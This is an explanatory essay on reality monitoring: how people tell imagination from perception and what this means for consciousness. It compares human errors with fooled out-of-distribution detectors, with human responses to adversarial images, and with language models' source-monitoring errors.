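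The estimated differences were −0.07 (95% range −0.33 to 0.22) in the first experiment and −0.14 (−0.44 to 0.15) in the second, close to the zero expected without insight. The criterion had shifted by 0.21 and 0.12, so full insight should have produced differences of about 0.42 and 0.24. Those values fall outside the ranges, but the differences expected from half as much insight fall inside them. The experiments are therefore good evidence against full insight but much weaker evidence that people had none.

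Participants showed some insight when the researchers asked them a general question at the end. On a scale where 50 meant that imagining the same grating had no effect and 100 meant that it made them much more likely to report one, the average answer was 68. The average for imagining a different grating was 47, not significantly different from 50. But people who believed they had been strongly influenced had not, on the whole, been influenced more than others. Participants may have relied on a general belief about how imagination works, without noticing individual errors.

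The confidence results also help answer an objection to the earlier experiments, that participants might see nothing unusual and just prefer to answer "yes". Such a preference would not necessarily make people more confident in their answer. But the effect on confidence is small, and people who had persuaded themselves that a grating was there might also report more confidence.

### Brain activity during the errors

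If imagination and perception contribute to one signal, some part of the brain should respond to their combined strength. Dijkstra and Fleming looked for this response in existing brain scans of 35 people who had rated how clearly they saw pictures and how vividly they imagined them. Activity in two frontal areas and the anterior insula, a region beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, varied with both ratings.

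The patterns of activity were similar too. A classifier trained to distinguish strong from weak experiences in perception could also do so in imagery, and vice versa, but it was right only 52% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dijkstra and Fleming found no effect of vividness or visibility on the overall level of activity in visual areas, although one might expect an effect if people judged reality by a simple threshold on signal strength.

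These scans involved no judgements about what was real. In a later experiment from Dijkstra's group, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), participants made such judgements. There were 26 of them, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*. They were more likely to report a pattern if they were imagining the same one, even when it wasn't there, and a matching pattern on the screen made their imagery more vivid, according to Scientific American. The threshold model predicts both effects.

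This time, the researchers did find a signal in a visual area, the fusiform gyrus. Activity there increased with the combined strength of imagery and perception, and changes in this activity predicted when people would confuse the two. The earlier scans could not connect the proposed signal to these errors.

The finding does not show that activity in the fusiform gyrus caused the errors, because deciding that a pattern is real might itself increase that activity through feedback from higher brain areas. A stronger test would change the activity directly, for example with brain stimulation, and check whether people's judgements change with it.

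### Why vividness cannot be the only cue

Everyday experience suggests that people use more than the strength of a signal to tell perception from imagination. Hardly anyone who sees a building faintly through thick fog thinks they are imagining it, and people rarely mistake even a very vivid daydream for their surroundings. The experiments with gratings in noise remove most of the other cues, because the pattern is simple, stays in one place and has no connection with anything around it. They may therefore exaggerate how much people normally rely on vividness.

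In *Imagery*, Reeves cites work from his laboratory in which people who reported very vivid imagery had slightly smaller Perky effects than those who reported moderate imagery. The opposite might be expected if vivid images are easier to confuse with real pictures. But the Perky effect can occur without any confusion, so this is only indirect evidence against a threshold on vividness.

Control over the image is the most obvious additional cue, but the evidence for it is also incomplete. People were more likely to report a grating when they imagined a matching one, so the brain did not simply discount what they intended to imagine. Dijkstra and colleagues now propose that the brain combines richness of detail and control in a way that depends on the task, and say researchers still need to find out when control matters.

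Another objection some philosophers raise to the usual description of Perky's result is that a person can be right that they are imagining but wrong about where a particular picture came from. Perky's participants knew they were trying to picture objects. They took a picture on the wall to be a product of that effort, but they did not mistake seeing for imagining in general. Similarly, someone who reports an imagined grating may know that they are imagining and still misjudge the stripes in front of them.

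This limits what the experiments imply about daily life, where people usually know whether they are daydreaming or looking around. The limitation matters less for PRM, because its proposed monitor has to judge the source of a particular signal. PRM still needs to explain why knowing that one is imagining does so little to prevent the error.

### Reality monitoring and hallucinations

According to Dijkstra and colleagues, people with schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder, dementia and some forms of Parkinson's disease can systematically confuse imagination with perception. Most of the clinical evidence comes from memory tests, in which people say whether they earlier perceived something or only imagined it. Source monitoring is the broader ability to judge where a memory came from.

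In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested reality monitoring in 45 healthy adults. Participants read or heard familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the second word was missing and they had to supply it. They then said the pair aloud or repeated it silently. Afterwards they saw or heard the first word again and judged whether they had perceived the second word, had imagined it or had never encountered the pair.

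When people misjudged the source of a word, they more often thought they had perceived an imagined word than the reverse. They were also less accurate for word pairs they had heard than for pairs they had read. Garrison and colleagues had predicted this difference, because a word repeated in inner speech resembles a heard word more than a printed one. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice. These findings support the prediction that errors increase as internal and external signals become more alike.

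Patients with schizophrenia do worse on these tests, even when they recognise the words as well as other people do. During the tests, they also show less activity in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex, which helps distinguish real from imagined information. A meta-analysis cited by Garrison and colleagues found that the tendency to attribute internal events to an external source was associated with hallucinations in patients and proneness to hallucinations in people without a diagnosis.

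A memory test measures a judgement made after the event, so it provides only indirect evidence about how people distinguish imagination from perception in the moment. Someone could correctly experience a word as imagined, then a few minutes later misremember it as one they had perceived. Garrison and colleagues think both kinds of judgement may share some decision processes, partly because patients with schizophrenia have difficulty with both.

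The first 2021 experiment tested this more directly and found no such connection. Dijkstra and colleagues gave its 96 participants a standard questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations, and the scores did not correlate significantly with false acceptances, sensitivity or criterion. This is some evidence against a strong relationship in healthy people. But a sample this size could easily miss a correlation below about 0.3, and the participants were detecting stripes, whereas the memory tests usually involve words.

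That difference may matter, because hallucinated voices could have a different cause from hallucinated images. One theory is that people hear voices when they fail to recognise their own inner speech. When someone speaks, the brain predicts the sound from a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. If it does something similar for inner speech, a missing or faulty prediction could make a person's own thoughts seem to come from someone else. But Garrison and colleagues note that forming a thought may not have the same physiological consequences as moving a muscle, and that there is no direct evidence of a system that compares predicted and actual sounds in this way.

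Dijkstra and Fleming accept that the brain may need such predictions for speech and movement, because the sensations people cause by acting can be as strong as those with an external cause. Visual imagery may usually be too weak to need cancelling. Their finding that people do not discount imagined stripes is therefore weak evidence about whether patients fail to discount inner speech.

### Hallucinating without being deceived

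A person can hallucinate without believing that what they experience is real. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have impaired vision and see things that are not there, but they generally know these things are unreal. In a lucid dream, the scene still feels real although the dreamer knows they are dreaming. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* uses both cases to separate the perceptual experience of reality from the belief that something is real. In ordinary dreams and many hallucinations, the two occur together.

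A delusion is a false belief that may begin with a hallucination or with a thought that the person does not recognise as their own. Garrison and colleagues also describe the possibility that poor reasoning keeps the belief going after the initial experience. A patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome has visual hallucinations but still reasons correctly about them. This agrees with Michel's account, in which the reality monitor's output strongly disposes a person to believe something but does not force them to.

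Most experiments on reality monitoring cannot distinguish how a person's monitor classified a signal from what the person believed about it, because they ask people only what they think was on the screen. Someone may answer "I imagined it" because their monitor classified the signal as internal, or because the signal seemed real but they knew they had been told to imagine something. Dijkstra and Fleming raise the second possibility for Perky's participants, who may have experienced the projected pictures as real and put them down to imagination because they could think of no other explanation. If so, their monitors classified the pictures correctly even though they wrongly believed they had imagined them.

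## Do fooled detectors err as people do?

Fooled detectors and people who confuse imagination with reality make some similar errors, but mostly for different reasons. A detector estimates whether an input is familiar, whereas a reality monitor estimates whether a signal comes from the present world. The two estimates often agree, because most of what people see is familiar and random noise is not. They differ for vivid mental images of familiar things and for real things that nobody has seen before.

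### Familiar or real

The table gives the correct verdicts for a detector trained on photographs of common animals and for the reality monitor of a person who knows the same animals.

| Case | Detector | Reality monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A cat in view | Familiar | Real |
| A vividly imagined cat | Familiar | Not real |
| An unknown deep-sea animal in view | Outlier | Real |
| Random activity in visual cells | Outlier | Not real |

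The imagined cat reaches a detector only if the system uses the same network to imagine things and to recognise them. The noise in the table is inside the perceptual system. Flickering noise on a screen is also an outlier for the detector, but a reality monitor should class it as real because it is really there.

A perfect detector would accept every vivid mental image of a cat, which is the main error a reality monitor has to prevent. It would also reject the deep-sea animal, and a person whose reality monitor did the same would look at a new species and think they were imagining it.

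Only some detector errors have a counterpart in human reality monitoring. When a perturbation makes a detector reject a photograph of a cat, the error resembles that of Perky's participants, who mistook real pictures for imaginary ones. Accepting random noise as familiar resembles mistaking spontaneous activity in face cells for a face. But attackers usually start with outliers such as a handwritten digit or a mailbox, which are real things in front of a camera. Someone who mistook a mailbox for a stop sign would have misidentified a real object, but their reality monitor would have correctly classed the signal as external.

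Suppose the monitor judges accuracy instead of source, as in the design that Butlin and colleagues sketched. Accepting "stop sign" for a mailbox would then be a false acceptance, because the representation is inaccurate. The human counterpart would be an illusion, in which a person misperceives something that is there. Michel's discriminator would make no error by accepting it, because it only has to sort external causes from internal ones.

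Gershman's formula for the best discriminator, $D^* = r/(r+g)$, quantifies the difference between familiar and real. $r$ is how common a signal is among real signals, and $g$ is how common it is among simulated ones. Suppose a clear view of the deep-sea animal has $r = 0.0001$ and $g = 0.00001$, because the animal is rare and the brain has never learned to simulate it. Then $D^*$ is 0.91, so the discriminator should accept the signal. Suppose a vivid image of a cat has $r = 0.01$ and $g = 0.03$. Then $D^*$ is 0.25, so the discriminator should reject it. A detector that measures only closeness to the training data, like the Mahalanobis detector, in effect uses $r$ alone. Since $r$ is a hundred times larger for the imagined cat, such a detector would accept the cat and reject the deep-sea animal.

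Some detectors do compare two groups. The adversarially trained discriminator of Azizmalayeri and colleagues learns to reject features that a generator produces, which brings it close to Gershman's proposal. But it also learns to reject photographs of unfamiliar things, so it would still get the deep-sea animal wrong if it were used to judge what is real.

### Overlapping signals and deliberate search

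Human confusions mostly fit the overlap account, in which an imagined signal and a real one can be equally strong. A perturbed digit seems different. A person can still easily see that it is a digit, so the pixels contain enough information to reject it, and the detector's boundary must be in the wrong place.

The contrast is less sharp if we compare the inputs to each mechanism. Many detectors use a network's features instead of the pixels, and the features of a perturbed digit can overlap with those of a real cat. In people, the brain as a whole has information about where a signal started, such as its route through the visual cortex, but the reality monitor may receive little more than the signal's strength. Both mechanisms could err because earlier processing has discarded information that would have prevented the mistake.

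The clearer difference is in how the confusing signals arise. Ordinary imagining produces a mental image that resembles a faint grating without any search, whereas a perturbation that fools a detector almost never arises by chance. Comparing fooled detectors with people in an imagery experiment therefore means comparing a worst case with a normal one.

It would be fairer to compare human errors with the errors that detectors make on ordinary images. Detectors can err often even without an attack. The softmax detector in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, for example, accepted about half of the outliers on CIFAR-10. It would also be fairer to compare fooled detectors with people shown images perturbed to fool them, and several researchers have tried to fool people this way.

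### Strength, content and new evidence

People with more vivid imagery more often report seeing a grating that isn't there. Similarly, detectors miss more outliers when the perturbation size ε is larger, though the direction of the perturbation matters at least as much.

Imagery also has a kind of direction, since imagining left-tilted stripes mainly affects reports of left-tilted stripes. But the imagined stripes are a weaker version of the stripes people report, so it is easy to identify what they confused with what. Perturbations often have no such visible content. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) discusses a well-known perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. People can't recognise any meaningful structure in it, even when it is magnified.

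The direction of the error is less useful for comparing detectors with people, because both can accept too much or reject too much. In an imagery experiment, the balance between these errors probably depends on how clear the grating is. For a detector, the attacker chooses which error to aim for.

New evidence can correct some of the errors that both people and detectors make. A person who is unsure about a shape can look for longer, walk around it or touch it. A detector usually gets one fixed image, although the system around it could collect more. Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, a small rotation or change of scale is usually enough to restore the original label. But researchers have also made three-dimensional objects, such as an orange with an unusual texture, that a network misclassifies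 from many angles.

Human errors can also persist. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, for example, new evidence may correct a person's belief that a hallucination is real but leave the hallucination unchanged.

### Do perturbed images fool people?

If a perturbation computed for a network had no effect on people, we would have good reason to call the network's errors alien. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such perturbations affect people. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because these are more likely to carry over to a new system. To some of the networks they added a first layer that blurs the outer parts of an image, as the eye does.

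Thirty-eight people saw images for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast patterns that limited further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. People could see a change of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original animal. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its overall strength but hardly affected the networks.

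People made more errors with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give a 95% range of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The experiment they describe had the same numbers of people in the same three tasks, so this is probably a further analysis of the same data rather than an independent replication.

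One condition resembles an attack that uses an outlier. Participants saw, for example, a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" by 40 levels, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three tasks. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour either wrong answer. But participants couldn't answer "neither", which is the answer an out-of-distribution detector is meant to give for an outlier.

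Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In each of three experiments, almost 400 people compared two versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like a certain thing, such as a cat, whether or not the photograph showed one. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the version the networks favoured roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

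In one of these experiments, people answered different questions about the same pair, such as which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they weren't just picking the less distorted image. With a perturbation of 2 levels, their choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations.

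These experiments are good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to subtle patterns in images, and that people are much less sensitive. A small preference between two strange pictures of an omelette is a much weaker effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. When participants had to name what a single perturbed image showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People learn from much richer experience than a set of still photographs, use vision for many tasks besides classification, and represent objects in three dimensions. The human visual system also has many feedback connections, which the usual image classifiers lack. Elsayed and colleagues also suggest that feedback may help people resist the perturbations when they have more time. Another possibility they raise is that people remain vulnerable,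 but perturbations computed for networks without feedback don't exploit the weakness. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so these experiments can only give a lower limit on how vulnerable people are.

### Networks that find human weaknesses

Networks trained on perturbed images have revealed much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of animals. They recruited 119 people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Instead of limiting each pixel value separately, the researchers limited the total length of the perturbation:

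$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} \delta_i^2} \;\leq\; 30$$

A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Changing every value by 1/255 would give a length of 1.5, and changing every value by 8/255 would give a length of 12. The typical distance between two photographs in the collection is about 130.

With perturbations of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network barely affected people. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

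The method also worked from other starting points. People chose the intended animal 55% of the time when the images started as ordinary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when they started as random noise. This resembles getting an outlier past a detector, but people again had to choose one of the nine animals, and the images made from noise were often unconvincing.

Whether these people were fooled at all is debatable. Elsayed and colleagues count people as fooled because the same images looked right to anyone with enough time. That standard is harder to apply here, because looking for longer did not help much within the range of viewing times tested. If a picture of a dog has gained enough frog features that most people call it a frog, "frog" may be a fair description of it. The 90% therefore isn't directly comparable to a detector's failure at 1/255, where the picture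 looks unchanged.

*L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar perturbations to help people learn visual categories, says one could call the added features "hallucinations" of both the model and the viewer, because the objects were not in front of the camera. In perceptual reality monitoring theory, that term is misleading because the frog's features are on the screen, so a reality monitor that classes them as external is correct.

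Gaziv and colleagues show that a network's training affects how strange its errors look. Fooling a detector with robust features, like that of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, might require a perturbation that also changes what people see. The detector's errors would then be less strange.

The match is incomplete, however, because people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a network of the same kind did to make as many errors. More generally, a network can withstand perturbations without sorting images as people do, according to the title of another paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

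People may also disagree with one another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images on the boundary between a network's categories look different to different people. For such images, there may be no single human answer to compare with the network's.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify the small images in CIFAR-10 after common attacks. Researchers testing networks on CIFAR-10 usually assume that a perturbation leaves an image looking the same, so some of the errors they count against networks may be ones people would make too.

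The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to an image that leave a network's label unchanged, and notes that researchers have not yet measured how people respond to such images.

### Looking like a cat and looking to be one

Some images that fool networks are meaningless patterns, which makes them closer to outliers than perturbed photographs are. Zhou and Firestone showed 48 such patterns to 200 people, with no time limit. For each pattern, people saw the label a network had given it and a random other label, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time. When other participants chose from all 48 labels and simply said what each pattern was, 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

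Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers dispute the conclusion that people and networks see these images in similar ways. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), they found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement dropped almost to chance. The 74% is therefore best read as a measure of how well people can guess when the answer options help them.

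Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and they do not claim that people recognised the patterns as objects. The networks they tested could not express this distinction, because they could only assign each image a label from a list. An out-of-distribution detector is supposed to add the option of rejecting the image. If it accepts a pattern that the classifier labels a bagel, the whole system treats something that only resembles a bagel as a bagel.

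A person can see the resemblance that fools the detector without mistaking the image for the thing it resembles. This is probably the clearest difference between the two.

### Has anyone tested whether perturbed images seem real?

In all these experiments, people judged what an image showed or resembled, not whether they had seen something or imagined it. Elsayed and colleagues found that people answered faster in the tasks where the perturbation influenced them most, which they suggest may reflect greater confidence. But they didn't collect confidence ratings, and people can be confident about what they are imagining.

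A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) comes a little closer. Participants judged whether someone had perturbed each of 50 images, with changes from 1/255 to 8/255. However, they were judging whether an image had been tampered with, not whether they were seeing or imagining it, since perturbed and untouched images alike were on the screen.

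There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge whether a perturbed image is real or imagined. Researchers could run one by adapting Dijkstra and Fleming's one-trial design. People would imagine a grating while watching noise that contains none. Half of them would see noise with a perturbation computed to make a network detect a grating, and the other half would see noise with the same pixel changes shuffled. If more people in the first group said the grating was real, the perturbation would have caused a reality-monitoring error. The perturbation would have to be too faint to look like a grating by itself, since otherwise those people would be right.

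### Language models that confuse their own words with a user's

Researchers have tested reality monitoring in machines more directly by asking language models where a word came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a word-pair test much like the one Garrison and colleagues gave people. In some trials, a model received both words and repeated the second. In others, it received only the first and supplied the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. Unlike an out-of-distribution detector, the model had to judge the word's source, which it could not do from familiarity alone.

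In the first experiment, the question about source came right after the word, which was still in the text the model was processing. All six models identified their own words every time. Results for words from the user varied more. In one version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B got 100% of them right, while the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, got 48%.

Many of the errors began before the model judged the source. A model sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the user's. If it then said that the word was its own, the answer was wrong by the rules of the test but arguably true. Copying errors don't explain all the mistakes, because even when the small Gemma model copied the word correctly in that version, it got only 54% of the sources right.

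The second experiment was more like a human memory test. The models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering questions about where the words had come from. Without feedback, they were right about 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, attributing the other 62% to the user. Garrison and colleagues found that people tend to err in the same direction.

The models resemble people less than this bias suggests, because people who have it still distinguish the sources well above chance, whereas most of the models had a sensitivity close to zero. A model that answered "from outside" at random 69% of the time, whatever the source, would get 69% of the user's words and 31% of its own right, which is close to the actual averages. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a sensitivity of about 2.0 after 10 word pairs and 1.6 after 20.

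The models resemble people more closely in how their confidence relates to their accuracy. In the second experiment, the models were on average no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Ranjan and colleagues cite a similar finding in people, who were equally certain of correct and incorrect answers about words they had imagined.

People are more likely to think they perceived an imagined word if it is closely related to others on the list. For the models, relatedness within word pairs had almost no effect on judgements of source, and in the first experiment it made copying slightly more accurate.

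Telling the models whether each answer was right had unexpected results. The small Gemma model's sensitivity fell to −0.95 with 10 word pairs. It still separated the two kinds of word but systematically gave the wrong source, like a detector whose AUROC has fallen far below 50%. Llama 3.3's sensitivity rose to 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half.

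Ranjan and colleagues did not test people, and they describe the comparison with earlier human studies as qualitative. Their six models do not include the strongest current systems. The second experiment, like the memory tests for people, measures a judgement made after the event.

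## What does a false verdict mean for conscious experience?

According to PRM, when a monitor mistakes an internal signal for a real one, the person consciously experiences something that is not there. This is how the theory explains hallucination. When a monitor mistakenly rejects a real signal, the person may not experience the stimulus at all, or the experience may seem imagined. Both claims rest on the disputed idea that a higher-order representation can make a person conscious of something even when the representation is wrong.

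### The four verdicts

Suppose a red dot appears on a screen and the monitor correctly accepts the signal. In Michel's account, the monitor then sends the belief system a pointer to the signal with the label "reflects the world as it is right now". The person consciously sees a red dot and is strongly disposed to believe that one is there.

In a false acceptance, the belief system receives the same kind of pointer and label as it does in accurate perception, but the signal came from inside the brain. If face cells fire by chance and the monitor accepts the signal, the person sees a face. Nothing in the pointer or the label shows the mistake, so the experience could be just like seeing a real face.

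As evidence, Michel cites studies in which neurons in visual areas happened to be more excitable just before a stimulus was due. At those moments, people more often report stimuli that are not there. When they have to tell two stimuli apart, they rate their confidence and the stimuli's visibility higher without being more accurate. Michel attributes these effects to the monitor's fixed assumptions about noise and calls them conscious hallucinations. But the extra activity might only make people more willing to say they saw something.

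If the monitor correctly treats the chance firing as noise, it sends no pointer. The cells still represent a face, but the person does not experience one.

Blindsight, in which a person responds to a stimulus without experiencing it, may be a false rejection with the same result. Michel notes that people with blindsight also can't bet sensibly on their own answers about such stimuli. This makes sense if confidence judgements rely on the same monitor.

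Healthy people can lose sight of something obvious too. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc stays still in front of a rotating grid of blue crosses and disappears from experience while remaining on the screen. One explanation is that an object that stays fixed against a moving background resembles a blind spot caused by damage to the retina. Michel suggests that the monitor discards the signal for this reason.

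Perky's participants made a different kind of false rejection. Many who were shown a projected picture of an upright banana reported imagining an upright banana. They were conscious of a banana, but it didn't seem real to them.

### How can an imagined thing be conscious?

Perky's result brings back the objection from imagery. If consciousness required the verdict "real", nobody could consciously picture a friend's face without hallucinating it.

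This objection applies most strongly to Gershman, because he suggests that conscious awareness occurs when the brain decides that a perceptual representation is accurate. He could limit the claim to perception, but then he would need another explanation for conscious imagery.

On Michel's account, the representation at address 101 can be conscious even if the output is "101 is internally generated", because that output still contains a pointer to it. The label affects whether the person seems to be seeing or imagining, and what they are disposed to believe. Michel writes that conscious states "typically" lead to strong dispositions to believe, which allows for exceptions.

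On this reading, the monitor can reject a signal either by sending no pointer or by labelling the signal as internal:

| Verdict | Example | Experience according to PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | A red dot on a screen | Seeing a red dot |
| False acceptance | Face cells that fire by chance | Seeing a face that is not there |
| Correct rejection, no pointer | Face cells that fire by chance | None |
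| Correct rejection, labelled internal | Picturing a friend's face | Imagining a face |
| False rejection, no pointer | A stimulus in blindsight | None, though the signal may guide behaviour |
| False rejection, labelled internal | Perky's projected banana | Seeming to imagine a banana |

The reply gives no rule for when a rejected signal disappears and when it seems imagined. An image that a contact lens holds still on the retina usually fades, whereas Perky's banana seemed imagined. Perky's participants were trying to picture things, which may have led the monitor to classify the signal as imagery instead of noise. But unwanted mental images are conscious too, so intention can't be the whole explanation. Without a rule, PRM can fit either outcome after the fact, which makes it harder to test.

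### Can a person be wrong about their own experience?

Philosophers have long argued about whether higher-order theories can cope with errors in higher-order representations. Joseph Levine imagined someone who has a first-order sensation of red but represents themselves as having a sensation of green. If they experience red, the higher-order state seems to have no effect on what they experience, and if they experience green, the same seems true of the first-order sensation.

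In *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, Rosenthal (2018) argues that if a person has a sensation of red but is aware of it as green, the conscious experience is of green. On his theory, a sensation is not conscious by itself, so the person's awareness of it determines what the experience is like. The sensation of red can still influence behaviour, since unconscious perceptions can affect how quickly people respond to later stimuli. Rosenthal argues that his critics assume that whatever guides behaviour must also determine how things seem, which he denies.

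Rosenthal also thinks such errors really happen. Dental patients sometimes feel pain during drilling when an anaesthetic or a missing nerve should make pain impossible. Once they learn that they are probably feeling vibration and fear, they feel vibration and fear when the drilling resumes, but they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. The example is less decisive than he suggests. Fear and vibration might produce a first-order representation of pain in the brain without any signal from the tooth, in which case the patients were right about what they felt.

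In a more ordinary example, someone who glances at a crowd may be aware of red and blue shirts but not of any particular shades, even though their visual system registered the shades. Ned Block objects that nobody can experience red without experiencing some shade of it. Rosenthal replies that Block is confusing the visual state, which has a particular shade, with what it is like to be in that state.

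### The missing target

Block's best-known argument, from 2011, concerns a higher-order state whose target does not exist. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, reconstruct it. Higher-order theorists accept two claims:

- If someone represents themselves in the right way as seeing red, they have a conscious experience of red.
- A state is conscious only if the person represents themselves as being in it.

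Suppose someone represents themselves as seeing red but has no first-order representation of red. The first claim implies that they have a conscious experience. The second implies that the conscious state must be the one they represent themselves as being in, but that state doesn't exist. The higher-order state does exist, but it can't be the conscious one because they don't represent themselves as being in it. They therefore have a conscious experience but no state that could be conscious. According to Weisberg (2011), Block called the higher-order approach "incoherent" and "defunct".

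Block's target is what he calls ambitious theories. *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar he taught, explains the distinction. An ambitious theory aims to explain what it is like to have an experience, while a modest one explains only what it takes for a person to be aware of a mental state. Block can accept a modest theory and still hold that people have experiences they are not aware of having. A higher-order theorist who adopts the modest version therefore avoids the contradiction but gives up the explanation of experience that made the theory interesting. A defender of PRM can't do this, because PRM is meant to explain why a blindsight patient has no visual experience.

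Rosenthal replies that the missing state is conscious, in the sense that the person represents themselves as being in it. Lau and Brown compare this to believing that a colleague wrote a letter of complaint when the colleague never did. The letter does not exist, but we can still describe what the complaint is about. Lau and Brown concede that some readers find it unacceptable to call a nonexistent state conscious. Berger, in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, avoids this problem by treating consciousness as a property of the person, so no state has to have it.

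Brown makes a larger change in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*. "HOROR" stands for "higher-order representation of a representation", and on this theory, having an experience is having the higher-order state. A person sees red consciously because they represent themselves as having a visual representation of red, whether or not they have one. So first-order sensing of bodily damage never feels like anything by itself. Brown admits that this is counterintuitive, but finds it no more surprising than the discovery in physics that there is no absolute simultaneity.

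Brown's theory avoids the contradiction because it no longer requires a person to be aware of the state that feels like something. Critics can still doubt that representing oneself as seeing red is enough to experience red, but that is a different objection from saying the theory is incoherent.

Lau and Brown also look for real cases, and point to some people with damage to the primary visual cortex who have the vivid hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome. If conscious vision needs feedback to that area, as some first-order theorists believe, these people should have no such experiences. But the damage spared other visual areas, so a first-order theorist could locate the missing representation there, as Lau and Brown acknowledge.

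Their other main case is an experiment on attention. Researchers showed stronger gratings where people were not attending than where they were, so that sensitivity was equal in both places. People reported gratings more often in the unattended place, whether or not one was there. In another task, they also rated gratings there as more visible, although they were no better at telling which way the gratings tilted.

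The proposed explanation is that attention makes a signal less variable, but people apply one threshold to both places. Suppose the attended signal averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unattended signal averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Without a grating, both average 0. Sensitivity is 2 in both places, but a shared threshold of 1 gives different results:

| Place | Gratings reported | False acceptances |
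|---|---|---|
| Attended | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Unattended | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Lau and Brown conclude that people can experience more than their first-order signals support. A sceptic could say that people were just more willing to answer "yes". In a follow-up study, the difference persisted even when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which makes a deliberate strategy unlikely. An automatic bias could still have affected their judgements without changing their experience.

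### Pointing without describing

In Michel's version of PRM, the monitor's output points to a first-order representation without describing what it represents. The monitor therefore can't describe a red signal as green, so Levine's case can't arise in its original form. The monitor could still point to the wrong representation, but then the person would presumably experience the content of that representation.

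Michel says that prefrontal activity should differ depending on whether a person is conscious of a stimulus, but need not differ depending on which one. But on Brown's theory, the difference between experiencing red and experiencing green lies in the higher-order state, so prefrontal activity should differ between the two.

A false "real" verdict also differs from a higher-order state with no target. When someone hallucinates a face because their face cells fired by chance, the pointer still refers to a first-order representation of a face. The monitor is wrong only about where that representation came from. Block's argument therefore does not apply to an ordinary false acceptance, though it would if a faulty monitor sent an address where nothing was stored.

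Brown discusses a similar theory, the "joint-determination" view, in which the higher-order state makes the person conscious and the first-order state supplies the particular colour or shape. If the first-order state were missing, as with an empty address, the person would seem to see something, but nothing specific.

Brown objects that this gives up much of what higher-order theories were supposed to explain. If the felt redness comes from the first-order state, it is unclear why there is no felt redness when nothing points to that state. It is also unclear how pointing could bring the redness into experience, since a thought like "I am in that state" does not describe what the state is like.

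Michel can reply that the belief system follows the pointer and finds the representation of red. This explains how someone comes to believe that they see red, but not why red looks as it does. He treats that as a separate question and suggests answering it with quality space theory, according to which colours look different because we can tell them apart. Red looks more like pink than like green because it is harder to distinguish from pink. PRM avoids the dispute about misrepresented colours by leaving the qualities of experience to another theory.

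### A separate feeling of reality

The monitor might do an important job without making anything conscious. *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force*, by Teng, argues that the feeling that something is real is a separate state that usually accompanies perception. It resembles the feeling of having a name on the tip of one's tongue, which comes from automatic monitoring of one's own memory. On this account, the brain produces the feeling of reality only if it judges that an external stimulus probably caused the experience. Teng proposes that this judgment relies on cues such as rich detail, little mental effort and easy processing.

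On this view, a false acceptance makes an imagined thing feel real, and a false rejection leaves a perception without the feeling of reality. The monitor's verdict does not create or remove the sensory experience in either case.

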